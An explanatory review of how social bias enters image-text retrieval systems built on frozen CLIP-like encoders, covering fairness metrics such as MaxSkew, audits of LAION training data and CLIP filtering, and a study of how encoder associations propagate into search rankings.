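# Social bias in image-text retrieval: what pretrained encoders pass on, and what graph links do to it

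## How does search with a frozen image-text encoder work, and where can bias enter?

Image-text retrieval is the task of finding images that match a written query, or texts that match an image. Photo libraries and online shops use it for search, and recommendation systems use the same methods to suggest items similar to the one a customer is viewing. Many of these systems rely on an image-text encoder, a pretrained model that turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in one shared space so that they can be compared. The best-known encoder is OpenAI's CLIP.

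Search results show social bias when they favour one group of people and nothing in the query gives a reason to. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, used CLIP to search a test set of Flickr photographs for "a person is cooking", and only two of the top ten pictures showed women. The query is neutral because it concerns people but names no gender, race or age. The sensitive attribute, meaning the property used to compare groups, is gender in this example. More precisely, it is perceived gender, since the labels come from captions or from annotators who look at the picture.

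A search for cooking that returns two women in ten images could have several causes. CLIP may associate cooking more closely with men, perhaps because its training data contained that association, or the test set may hold few photographs of women in kitchens. In systems that also use links between items, as many recommenders do, the links are another possible cause. Researchers have measured bias in encoders and in the rankings they produce. Others have studied fairness in graph learning, but much of that work concerns social networks, where the nodes are people rather than pictures, so its findings may not apply to image search.

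### Contrastive pretraining

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They gathered the pairs with a list of 500,000 search terms, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of deciding which caption, as a whole, belongs to which image. In each training step, an image encoder and a text encoder turn a batch of N pairs into vectors, and the program computes the similarity of all N × N combinations of image and caption. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Researchers call this method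 contrastive because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step compared about a billion combinations.

This objective does not distinguish cues that belong to the scene from cues that merely tend to accompany it. Suppose that captions with the word "nurse" mostly go with pictures of women. Visual signs that someone is a woman then help the model pick the right picture out of 32,768, so training will pull "nurse" towards those signs. This argument is based on the training method rather than on measurements, but it explains why researchers looked for bias.

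Later encoders keep this design but change the details. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of openly released encoders from Google DeepMind, trained to judge separately whether each image-caption combination is a match. The training dataset, WebLI, contains 10 billion images and 12 billion texts in 109 languages. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls contrastive pretraining of paired encoders the dominant paradigm for reusable visual representations. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, as its core model for image retrieval.

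### From query to ranked list

Once somebody has trained the encoder, search takes four steps.

1. The system passes every item in the collection through the image encoder once and stores the resulting vectors. The collection is the set of items that the system searches or recommends from, and it is usually quite distinct from the encoder's training data.
2. A user types a query, and the text encoder turns it into a vector c.
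3. For every stored image vector v, the system computes the cosine similarity, S(v, c) = v · c / (‖v‖ ‖c‖). The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.
4. The system sorts the items by this score and returns the k highest, the "top k".

A "more like this" recommendation uses the stored vector of the item on the screen in place of the query. In both search and recommendation, only the order of the scores affects what the user sees. A shift of 0.02 in an item's score matters only if it moves the item past others, which may well happen in a large collection where many candidates have nearly equal scores.

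Most operators leave the encoder frozen, meaning they keep its weights unchanged after pretraining, mainly to save computation. Xue and Wu (2026) explain in *Multimodal Graph Learning*, a survey of models that combine images, text and links, that a frozen encoder has to process the items only once, and all later work uses the cached vectors. An operator who trains the encoder must process the items again in every round of training. Few operators could retrain CLIP from scratch anyway. Wang and colleagues call its training process almost unreproducible, given the computing power and data it needs. Any change to the encoder also makes the stored vectors obsolete. SigLIP 2 shares its predecessor's architecture so that users can swap in the new weights, but they still have to embed the whole collection again.

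A search system that uses a frozen encoder inherits the associations in the encoder's vectors, including biased ones. These associations affect every query until someone corrects the vectors or the ranking, or rebuilds the index with another encoder.

### Links between items

Many collections contain relations as well as pictures. A collection graph records these relations as links between nodes, which are items and sometimes users. The most common example is joint purchase. *Mosaic of Modalities* (2024), a benchmark for learning on such graphs, includes a graph of Amazon sports products in which each node has a photograph and a title, and links join products that customers buy together. *When Graph meets Multimodal* (2024) builds similar graphs from Amazon's "also-buy" and "also-view" records. Links between paintings can also record a shared artist or genre, as in the art graph that *InstructG2I*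 (2024) describes.

Combining the encoder's output with the links gives a multimodal-attributed graph. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Multimodal Graph Foundation Models*, write it as G = (V, E, X_I, X_T), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of links. X_I and X_T are tables that hold the nodes' image vectors and text vectors, with one row per node. Each vector is 768 numbers long and comes from a frozen encoder such as CLIP. Others, including Xue and Wu, define the graph by its raw images and texts and leave the choice of encoder open. The narrower definition is more useful for retrieval with a frozen encoder.

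The links affect the ranking through neighbour averaging, which the literature calls message passing: the system mixes each item's vector with those of the items linked to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, give the standard form, here for links of equal strength:

x̄ᵢ = xᵢ / (dᵢ + 1) + Σⱼ xⱼ / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1))

Here xᵢ is the vector of item i, dᵢ is the number of its links, and the sum runs over the items j that share a link with i. If every item has the same number of links, the formula is a plain average of the item and its neighbours. A product with nine links then keeps a tenth of its own vector and takes nine tenths from other products. If the numbers of links differ, a neighbour with many links gets less weight than a neighbour with few. A second round of averaging brings in items two links away, and each further round reaches one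 link further.

Full graph networks place trained layers between rounds of averaging. Wu and colleagues removed everything but the averaging and one final classifier, and accuracy on their test tasks barely fell. This fits their suspicion that most of the benefit came from the averaging. Averaging has no weights to train, so a system can run it once over frozen vectors before any other step. Recent designs do much the same. *NTSFormer* (2025) averages text and image vectors over several rounds in advance, and *CAMPA* (2026) spreads vectors from a frozen encoder over the graph, with an added exchange between text and images.

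These papers come from the graph literature, and their main tasks are sorting products into categories and predicting missing links. Some also test retrieval, but only in the narrow sense Xue and Wu describe, where one half of an item, such as its text, is used to find the other half. A free query about people is a different test. But plain averaging leaves every item's vector in the encoder's original space, so an operator could still score such a query against the averaged vectors.

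For questions about groups, the most relevant property of the graph is the same-group link share, h, which is the fraction of an item's links that lead to items of the same group. Researchers call a high value homophily. Benchmark papers usually report a different figure. Xue and Wu, for example, count links between items of the same labelled class, typically a product category. A shop's graph could score high on that measure while its links were unrelated to the gender of the models in the photographs, or score low while most links joined photographs of models of the same gender.

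### Four places where bias can enter

Bias can first enter through the training data. Tschannen and colleagues distinguish imbalance in numbers, such as more men than women in the pictures, from imbalance in association, such as men appearing with some occupations and women with others. They filtered WebLI to reduce both before training SigLIP 2.

The encoder is a separate source of bias because two encoders can learn different associations from similar data. Tschannen and colleagues measured how often a model matches pictures of random objects to "men" rather than "women". A large version of the older SigLIP chose "men" about 85.5% of the time, 35.5 percentage points from an even split. The SigLIP 2 model of the same size was 7.3 points from an even split. The filters can't be credited with all of this improvement, since SigLIP 2 also changed the training objective and the mixture of languages.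 Tschannen and colleagues also found that larger models tended to show less of this bias than smaller ones, which is stronger evidence that the encoder itself plays a role.

The image collection can skew search results even if the encoder adds no bias. If a photo library holds nine pictures of male pilots for every picture of a female pilot, a ranking unaffected by gender would show men in about nine of every ten results for "a pilot". Whether that is fair depends on the gender split chosen as the target.

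Bias can, finally, enter through the graph. Purchase links reflect customers' buying habits, which may differ by gender or age, and artist links connect works whose sitters may have much in common. Neighbour averaging carries these patterns into the vectors and, depending on h, may strengthen or weaken a skew. The links may also depend on the encoder. Flickr30K, a standard set of captioned photographs, has no graph of its own, so *Toward Effective Multimodal Graph Foundation Model* (2026) builds one by linking images whose features are most similar. If those features come from an encoder's vectors, an association in the encoder can enter twice, through the vectors and through the choice of neighbours.

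### Three meanings of bias

Researchers use "bias" for at least three quantities: an association between a group and a concept, a group's share of the results, and a difference in accuracy between groups. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), a study of 29 CLIP models, separates accuracy from the other two. Separating those two from each other is also useful.

Association bias is a tendency of the embeddings, seen in the scores before any cut-off, to place one group nearer than another to a concept. Wang and colleagues measure it as the mean similarity between an occupation's name and pictures of men in that occupation, minus the same mean for women. On pictures from Google's image search, CLIP's difference was +0.022 for "pilot", in favour of men, and −0.025 for "telemarketer", in favour of women. Raw cosine scores have no natural scale, so the size of these differences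 is hard to interpret on its own. Dividing the difference by the spread of scores within a group gives the standardised gap, which is easier to compare between encoders.

The second meaning concerns what the user sees. Skew, in plain words, is the difference between a group's share of the top results and a stated target share. The usual measure of it comes from recruitment, where Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, needed a way to check LinkedIn's search for job candidates. For a group g with share p(g) among the top k results and target share q(g), they define

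Skew@k(g) = ln( p(g) / q(g) )

MaxSkew@k = the largest Skew@k(g) over all groups

The logarithm puts a group at twice its target share and a group at half its target share equally far from zero, with opposite signs. It is undefined when a group is missing from the results, so an implementation needs to adjust for that case. MaxSkew@k can't fall below zero because the actual and target shares each add up to one, so if one group is under its target, another must be over.

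Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the normalised difference between groups:

Δ@k = (men − women) / (men + women)

The counts include only pictures in the top k that show a single gender. A positive value means the results skew toward men.

If ten results show eight men and two women, and the collection is half women, the men's skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the women's is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. MaxSkew@10 is the larger of the two, 0.47. The normalised difference is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If the collection were 80% men and its own shares were the target, MaxSkew@10 would be 0, but the normalised difference would still be 0.6 because its target is always an equal split.

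Papers choose different targets. Ramos and colleagues use each group's share of all the images in the test, while *They're All Doctors* (2024) uses equal shares for all groups. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, describes the measure as strongly normative because it depends on this choice. The arithmetic is also worth checking when comparing papers. Geyik and colleagues illustrate their formula with a target of 40% men and a result of 20%, and print the skew as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. The natural logarithm in their definition gives −0.69.

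Chance is a larger problem for short lists. Ten random draws from a big collection that is half women will split 8 to 2 or worse, in either direction, about one time in nine. MaxSkew@10 measures the size of the imbalance but not its direction, so such random lists average about 0.21 rather than zero. An average of 0.2 over many queries is therefore no evidence of bias at k = 10 with this target. Ramos and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the top 1,000 results from about 108,000 faces.

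The normalised difference has the advantage of averaging zero under random draws. But because it is signed, opposite biases cancel when Wang and colleagues average it over all queries. A system that returned only men for half the queries and only women for the other half would get a perfect score.

Both measures also ignore the order within the top k, so two women in first and second place count the same as two women in ninth and tenth. To account for order, Geyik and colleagues propose the normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL). It compares the group shares with the target at every cut-off down the list and gives the early cut-offs more weight. However, NDKL does not show which group is disadvantaged. According to the survey on hiring, a group's surplus at some ranks also makes the value worse instead of offsetting its shortage at others.

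Men and women can have unequal shares of the top results even when the measured association, the difference in their mean similarity to the query, is zero. Suppose men's and women's pictures have the same mean similarity to "a doctor giving a lecture", but the men's scores vary more. Men will then fill most of the top places, because more of the highest scores will be theirs.

The third meaning, unequal accuracy, concerns whether the system finds the right item equally often for each group. Recall@k is the fraction of queries for which the correct item appears among the top k, and the gap in recall between groups a and b is

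Gap@k = Recall@k(a) − Recall@k(b)

An encoder could match captions to photographs of men and women equally accurately and still return eight men for every two women when the query is gender-neutral. This is because matching a detailed caption to one particular photograph may depend mostly on clothes, objects and setting, and little on gender.

Ramos and colleagues check whether each image's correct caption is among the top five results, then summarize the differences between groups in a single number. They rescale the groups' recalls to add up to one and measure how far these shares are from equal using KL-divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Recalls of 60% and 50% differ by 10 percentage points and give a divergence of about 0.004. Recalls of 6% and 5% give the same divergence, although they differ by only one point and the system misses the correct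 caption for nearly all images in both groups.

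## What have audits of the encoders' training data found?

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, so most audits cover LAION-400M, an open substitute that the organisation LAION published in 2021. It pairs images from web pages archived by Common Crawl with their alt text, the descriptions that web pages provide for people who can't see the images. OpenCLIP, a project that trains open versions of CLIP, has trained several encoders on LAION-400M, so researchers can compare those encoders with their training data.

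### Who appears in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the whole dataset rather than in a sample. LAION distributes web addresses instead of the images themselves, and images disappear over time, but the team's copy from September 2022 still held 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the original.

They first ran a detection program, YOLO11, which drew a box around every person it found, 277 million in all. They discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels for such small pictures did not reliably match human judgement. That left about 200 million boxes in 107.5 million images. One annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% the program had boxed an object, and in 7.5% it had missed a person.

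Girrbach and colleagues trained classifiers to label the 200 million boxes, which were too many to label by hand. For perceived gender, they first used three multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, to label three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. Starting from a SigLIP encoder, they then trained a classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models. They used a similar procedure for perceived race or ethnicity, with seven groups, but also required a matching word in the alt text, such as "Korean" or "Arab".

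Two people then labelled 648 of the images. They never contradicted the classifier on male versus female, and disagreed with it only about which pictures were too unclear or mixed to label. Race was harder to label. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.64 between the classifier and the people and 0.65 between the two people. The classifier therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but its labels can't be more certain than the human judgements they are based on. The labels also describe how someone looks in a picture, which may differ from how that person identifies, and they leave out non-binary people.

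About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so men make up 55% of the people with a clear gender label. White people are the largest racial group, at about 28% of boxes, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each appear in only a small fraction of boxes. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, and the classifier marks White people "unclear" more often than others, so their real share is probably higher.

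Only 17% of the images show both men and women. Alt text describes a whole image, so if a picture shows only men, training pairs every word of its text with men.

The size of the male surplus depends on the labelling tool. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million web addresses from the 2024 re-release of LAION's larger successor dataset. Fewer than half of the addresses still led to an image, and these images contained 79,902 usable faces. The share of men was 57 to 61% according to the face classifier FairFace and above 70% according to another, DeepFace. The margin of error from sampling is about half a percentage point, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the tools. Both classifiers labelled 50 to 60% of the faces as White. Both also found more women than expected among younger people and more men than expected among older people,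 with the change at age 30 for FairFace and 40 for DeepFace.

### Crime words and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues measured how strongly the data associates different groups with crime, which a count of men and women doesn't show. Among images whose alt text contained any of 63 crime words, such as "thief" or "fraud", the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of Middle Eastern people was three times as high, and that of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people were 13 to 20% higher, while those of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

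The captions counted in these figures don't necessarily call the people pictured criminals. A caption with the word "arrest" may accompany a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, and the word list includes "battery", which can also mean a product. But contrastive training raises the similarity between the picture and the whole caption, whatever the person's role.

Girrbach and colleagues also scored the tone of the captions with VADER, a program that rates words as positive or negative. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, against 21% for images of women. The rate was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. A second tool, which detects hate speech, particularly against women and immigrants, flagged captions more often when the image showed women. Many of the captions it scored highly were sexual. A single score for "negative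 content" would therefore hide part of the pattern, because men appear more often with crime and negative words, while women appear more often with hateful or sexual ones.

### How much of the encoders' bias does co-occurrence explain?

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether encoders trained on LAION-400M reproduce these associations for gender, using words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". Most of the words came from a study of online images by Guilbeault and colleagues (2024), and the rest from So-B-IT, a word list for testing stereotypes in image-text encoders. Girrbach and colleagues kept only words that occur at least 100 times in the captions, which left 2,261 from the Guilbeault study and 356 from So-B-IT.

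For each word c, they took all captions that contain it and kept those whose image shows only women or only men. The share of images with women is the dataset's bias for that word. They measured the encoder's bias with two sets of pictures, F of women and M of men:

d(c) = [ mean of cos(x, c) over F − mean of cos(y, c) over M ] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over F and M together

This is the standardised gap, but with the spread calculated over both groups together. Finally, they fitted a straight line to all the words, with dataset bias on one axis and encoder bias on the other, and calculated R², the fraction of the variance in d(c) that the line accounts for.

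R² was 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other picture sets. Twelve CLIP models showed the same trends, and R² was 0.63 and 0.64 for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The fit was weaker for the words from So-B-IT, probably because many are general adjectives that often describe things other than people. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that simple co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in these models.

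R² is high if the words that go most with women in the data also go most with women in the encoder. An R² of 60 to 70% doesn't mean that 60 to 70% of the bias would disappear if the data were balanced. If an encoder doubled every association in the data, or moved every word towards men by the same amount, R² would stay the same, because the fitted line would only become steeper or shift. CLIP seems to have such a shift, since words that occur about equally often with women and men in LAION-400M tend to lean towards men in its embeddings. However, the position of zero also depends on the pictures in F and M.

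Several things could explain the remaining 30 to 40%. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raises R² by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues think indirect co-occurrence is a more promising explanation. A word may rarely appear with pictures of women but often appear beside other words that do, and the encoder may learn the association through them. The paper's co-occurrence counts don't capture this. The training procedure may also amplify some associations. Part of the remainder is probably noise, because even with 100 single-gender images for a word, the share of women has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and some words have fewer images.

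The line also predicts poorly within some groups of words. Of the 59 crime words tested, all except "felony" lean towards men in both the data and the encoder, but how strongly a word leans in the data hardly helps to predict how strongly it leans in the encoder. The small number of words may be one reason. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with pictures of people who are not White, so the 60 to 70% figure applies only to gender.

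The result is also a correlation. Words that often appear with men may also appear with suits, uniforms or a certain style of photograph, and the encoder may have learned from those. Establishing the cause would require training the same encoder twice, changing only how often women and men appear with each word, which Girrbach and colleagues didn't do.

### Earlier audits and the effect of scale

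The first audit of LAION-400M appeared within weeks of its release. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into the dataset's public search page, which returned pornographic images for terms such as "Latina" and "aunty". They recognised that the search page might be responsible, since it ranked the images with CLIP, so they also searched the captions directly. A sexual term appeared in the caption or web address of 34% of the entries matching "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 28% of those matching "Latina" and 16% of those matching "nun".

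These percentages support the suspicion that the dataset itself was at fault, but the count was crude. One of the terms was "hot", and if the program also matched parts of words, it would have flagged every address containing "photo" or "hotel". Birhane and colleagues said the task needed more sophisticated methods than string matching.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) next examined whether a larger dataset is cleaner. *Into the LAION's Den* compares 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a successor with about two billion English pairs. A language classifier gave each caption a probability of being hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive. The rate of captions above the cut-off was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset, but both rates were low, with at most about 0.7% of captions hateful in the larger dataset and 0.6% in the smaller one. The larger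 dataset was also filtered less strictly. LAION keeps a pair only if CLIP scores its image and text as similar enough, and it had lowered the required cosine similarity from 0.3 to 0.28, which may account for the extra hateful text.

A third audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), tested encoders rather than captions. It gave 14 OpenCLIP models portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, all in the same grey T-shirt and with a neutral expression. Each model matched every portrait to one of eight labels, which included "human being", "animal", "thief" and "criminal". In the larger models, training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it lowered the probability by 20% and 47% respectively.

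The result for larger models comes from a single design, with two saved versions trained on the smaller dataset and one on the larger. The method also magnifies small differences because it multiplies cosine similarities by 100 before converting them into probabilities. A lead of 0.01 therefore makes one label 2.7 times as likely as another. The audit shows that more data doesn't reliably remove such associations, but it is only weak evidence that more data makes them worse.

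Other comparisons of dataset size disagree too. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), Berg and colleagues (2022) measured gender bias in nine CLIP models and found that those trained on larger datasets tended to have less of it. But according to Girrbach and colleagues, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) found that OpenCLIP models had twice as much gender skew, and more racial skew, when trained on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M. Al Sahili and colleagues also compared two models of equal size, each trained on 400 million pairs. The one trained on LAION-400M had more gender bias, and OpenAI's CLIP had more racial bias. Size can't explain these differences, so the most likely cause is the content of the data.

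*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied the traits that people and encoders associate with faces. CLIP models trained on larger datasets had biases structured more like those of humans. An encoder could therefore become less biased on one measure even as another shows its prejudices becoming more human-like.

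### Does the choice of data matter more than its size?

Ghate and colleagues approached the question with many more models: 131 CLIP models, with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets of between 12 million and 5 billion pairs. They didn't need access to the data, only to the trained encoders, so they could include models with closed training sets. Their measure of association bias is the Embedding Association Test, which researchers adapted from psychological tests of implicit attitudes. It compares two groups, X and Y, by how close their embeddings lie to pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures:

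s(w) = mean similarity of w to pleasant items − mean similarity of w to unpleasant items

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that the encoder places X nearer to pleasant things. The tests compared European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old people. They also compared flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons. Combining pictures and text in different ways gave 26 tests, which produced 3,406 results across all the models. In 79% of those results, d had the sign that Ghate and colleagues expected from studies of people.

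Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor on d with the others held constant. Only dataset family had a significant effect; architecture, number of parameters and dataset size did not. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs, d was 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN, which a neural network had filtered for quality. It was 0.31 to 0.40 higher for seven other families, including CLIP's own data (0.35) and LAION (0.33). They conclude that the choice of data is the strongest predictor of bias, that filtering for quality tends to increase bias, and that Berg and colleagues' result on size doesn't hold more widely.

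The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because the case against filtering depends mostly on DFN. All the coefficients are comparisons with CC12M, and the other families, apart from DFN, differ little from one another. DataComp, which Ghate and colleagues class as filtered for quality, scores only 0.03 above LAION, which was itself filtered with CLIP.

The tests also mix social bias with ordinary knowledge. Nearly a third of them concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. An encoder that recognises these well will place flowers nearer to pleasant things, and models with higher d on these tests performed better on standard tasks, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82. Filtering for quality produces better encoders, so it could raise the average d without making them more prejudiced. Another difficulty is that a higher d on the gender test means a more favourable association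 for women than for men. That test doesn't cover occupations, so it can't be used to predict whether a search for "a doctor giving a lecture" will return mostly men.

The regression suggests another explanation for Berg and colleagues' finding about dataset size, rather than refuting it. Because the regression controls for dataset family, it can detect an effect of size only within families that come in several sizes. If the larger datasets in a group of nine models happened to come from less biased sources, size would appear to reduce bias even if it weren't the cause. That would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has tested it on the nine models.

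CC12M's captions use the word "person" in place of people's names, and Ghate and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low bias of encoders trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on CC12M and found nearly the same mix of groups as in LAION-400M, with an even higher share of White people. If both results are right, the mix of groups can't explain why the encoders differ in bias, but the wording of the captions might. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues likewise warn that an imbalance in a dataset doesn't translate simply into bias in a model. But CC12M is also the smallest of the datasets, so its encoders may have weaker associations of every kind.

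### What a CLIP filter removes

Filtering also changes who appears in the data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined the filter in DataComp, a benchmark for building training datasets. They applied it to 12.8 million raw image-text pairs from the web. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and text CLIP scores as most similar, which here meant a cosine similarity above 0.243. They compared pass rates, the fraction of each group's pairs that the filter keeps.

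Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" had lower pass rates than captions with other identity words. 48% of English captions passed, compared with 30% of all captions, which raised the share of English from 35.5% to about 57%. CLIP learned from English text, so it identifies good matches in other languages less often. Websites from Western countries also had higher pass rates than those from elsewhere.

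For gender, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face analysis service on a sample and kept about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because a group already under-represented loses more of its images. The effect looks smaller as a share of the images, with men going from about 59% to 62%. In a second method, which compared the faces with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, images of men also passed the filter slightly more often than images of women, 28% against 25%.

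Race doesn't follow the same pattern. Images that the second method classed as Black had the highest pass rate, followed by those classed as Latino, White and Asian. The filter therefore didn't simply favour the majority, since White people made up two thirds of the sample before filtering. The result for gender also varies with age. Among the youngest people, girls passed more often than boys, and the male advantage began at about 20.

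The filter also affects associations. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also contained a word for men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" if they contained a word for women. This would follow if CLIP gives higher scores to pairs that fit its own associations. An encoder trained on the pairs that passed may then learn CLIP's associations. LAION went through the same kind of filter, so some of the co-occurrences that Girrbach and colleagues counted may reflect CLIP's associations as well as those on the web.

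Hong and colleagues don't claim that CLIP rejects images because of the people in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, and their image-text pairs would then pass even a neutral filter. Separating the two explanations would require changing the person in an image while keeping everything else the same, which they leave for later work.

Researchers can run these checks on open datasets, but OpenAI has not fully described how it filtered CLIP's training data, and Google's WebLI, the source for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, is closed. In 2024, a team led by Alabdulmohsin labelled gender and profession in a billion WebLI image-text pairs but, as Girrbach and colleagues point out, released neither the labels nor enough detail for others to reproduce them. An operator who uses one of these encoders can test its embeddings and rankings, but can't trace a bias to the images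 and captions that may have caused it.

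## How closely do search rankings follow a frozen encoder's biases?

The easiest way to check an encoder for bias is to compare a few dozen similarities, without running a search. This test measures association bias, which may or may not predict who appears in the search results.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested this link directly in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. Ghate also led the study of 131 CLIP models, but this one covers only three encoders: OpenAI's CLIP B/32 and CLIP L/14, which differ in size, and Salesforce's BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model. For each picture or sentence, the team calculated an association score, ran a search with that item as the query, and scored the results. They then checked whether the two scores ranked the items in the same order.

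### How the propagation study works

The association score is a version of the Embedding Association Test that handles one item at a time:

es(w, A, B) = [ mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

Here w is the embedding of a single item, such as a portrait, and A and B are two sets to compare it with, such as positive and negative words. A score above zero means that w is closer to A than to B. This version of the test scores each portrait separately, which makes it possible to compute a correlation across portraits. The two-group version gives only one number for a whole encoder.

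The study used four sets of material:

- **Faces.** There are 6,000 portraits, 1,000 each of Asian, Black and White men and women. The Chicago Face Database has only 597 people, so Ghate and colleagues used an image generator to blend pairs of people from the same group.
- **Group names.** These are 864 phrases such as "Black woman", each made of a race word and a gender word.
- **Scenes.** 822 people had rated 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and landscapes from unpleasant to pleasant, a scale that psychologists call valence.
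- **Words.** About 20,000 English words come with similar human ratings.

The team put each word or phrase into six plain sentences, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged the results. Every search returned the top 500 items. Depending on the experiment, the score for a search was either the mean valence of those items or the share that belonged to a given group.

One experiment tests whether portraits that lie nearer to negative words also retrieve more negative words. The following example covers Black women and one encoder.

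1. The program compares each of the 1,000 portraits of Black women with the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative words. Suppose that a portrait has a mean similarity of 0.21 to the positive words and 0.23 to the negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its association score is then −1.
2. It uses the same portrait as a query and retrieves the 500 nearest of the 20,000 words.
3. It averages the human valence ratings of those 500 words.
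4. After doing this for all the portraits, it calculates Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the association scores and the average ratings. The value is 1 if both put the portraits in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

There are eight experiments, because Ghate and colleagues paired the materials in four ways and ran each pairing in both directions. These are the average correlations:

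| What the experiment compares | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of scenes and words (baseline) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Group in faces and in group names (baseline) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Valence of what faces or group names retrieve | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Groups that pleasant and unpleasant items retrieve | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The first pairing involves no social groups, so its two directions and three encoders give 2 × 3 = 6 analyses. The other six experiments each cover three encoders and six groups, which gives 6 × 3 × 6 = 108. Over all 114 analyses, ρ averages 0.83, with a spread of 0.10. Only the 72 analyses in the last two rows concern bias, and they average about 0.82.

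### How much of the correlation follows from the design?

The association score and the search use the same similarities. The score compares a portrait with 50 words, and the search then sorts 20,000 words, including those 50, by the same cosines. Suppose that the similarity between portrait w and word t depends partly on the word's valence V(t):

cos(w, t) = α + β·V(t) + ε

The slope β measures how strongly this portrait leans towards positive words, and ε covers everything else. The numerator of the association score is roughly β times the difference in valence between the two sets of 25 words, and the mean valence of the top 500 also rises with β. Portraits with a higher β therefore tend to score higher on both measures, whatever causes the lean.

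If an encoder placed words at random, a portrait's similarity to 50 of them would barely predict its similarity to the other 19,950, and ρ would be close to zero. The high correlation therefore depends on something the encoder has learned, but it may have learned only to place positive words near one another. The baselines fit this explanation, since scenes give about the same correlation (0.84) as faces (0.81).

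Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the link can't be trivial, because its strength differs between social groups. They accept that their study doesn't fully establish causality, but argue that its controlled materials justify the word "propagation". The argument from group differences is not very convincing. In the equation above, ρ falls whenever β varies little within a group compared with ε, so a group whose portraits the encoder represents similarly would have a low correlation even if the link were purely mechanical. Changing the associations and checking whether the search results change with them, as studies of debiasing methods do, would give better evidence.

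The correlation is also a poor measure of differences between groups, because Ghate and colleagues calculate it within each group. If every portrait of a Black woman retrieved words one point more negative than before, the order of those portraits would stay the same and so would ρ. An encoder could have a correlation of 0.9 in all six groups even if it retrieved much more negative words for some groups than for others.

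The paper compares groups using the association scores themselves. Black women had the most negative average, at −1.43, followed by Black men at −1.31. White men and women averaged 0.44 and 0.45, and Asian women had the highest average, at 1.21. These values are standardised, so they show how the groups rank relative to one another, not how negative any association is in absolute terms.

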